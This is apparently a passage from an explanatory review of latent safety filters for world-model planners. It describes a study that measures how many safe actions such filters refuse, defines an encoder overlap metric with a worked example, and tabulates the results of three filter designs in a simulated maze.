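| Observed prediction error | Any mismatch that shows up in the encoded images, whatever its cause | Errors that haven't happened yet; anything the encoder leaves out | At least one wrong prediction first; about twice the computing time in Cao and Bansal's test |

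Density and disagreement suit dangers where a single mistake could be catastrophic, such as a cliff edge missing from the recordings, while observed error suits gradual changes, such as worn tyres, where early mistakes are small. A filter could use both kinds of signal, but Cao and Bansal tested them as alternatives.

### How many safe actions does a filter refuse?

A filter that refused every action would never cause a crash, so a filter's safety record means little without a count of the safe actions it refuses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that many of these unnecessary refusals can come from the latent state. If an encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one nearly the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike.

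They divide latent states and actions into small groups called *cells*, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells, with 60 in a cell without unsafe actions, 30 in a cell with one unsafe action and 10 in a cell with twenty. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 40 safe actions to refuse every unsafe one. Real filters can distinguish between actions in the same cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing encoders but doesn't limit how well every filter can perform.

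Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs on a simulated ball in a maze. One wall block was in a random place each time and was visible only in the camera images. The first filter used the planner's latent state, the second used a latent state from a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

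| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, when the block was the hazard | Goals reached | Runs that hit a wall | Runs that hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

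The planner's encoder had left the block out almost entirely. When Mootz and colleagues moved only the block, so that a safe action became unsafe, the filter using this encoder never changed its decision. Its average rate was 2%, but its rate of collisions with the block was 15%. Everything in this test was in distribution, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but it touched the walls more often than with either of the other two filters. These results come from one maze and one world model. The overlap also changes with cell size, although the separate encoder ranked the same at every size tested.

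The calibration to 2% also applies only to actions like the random ones in the recordings. A planner chooses actions because the model rates them highly, so its unsafe proposals may be the hardest for a filter to recognise. Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work.
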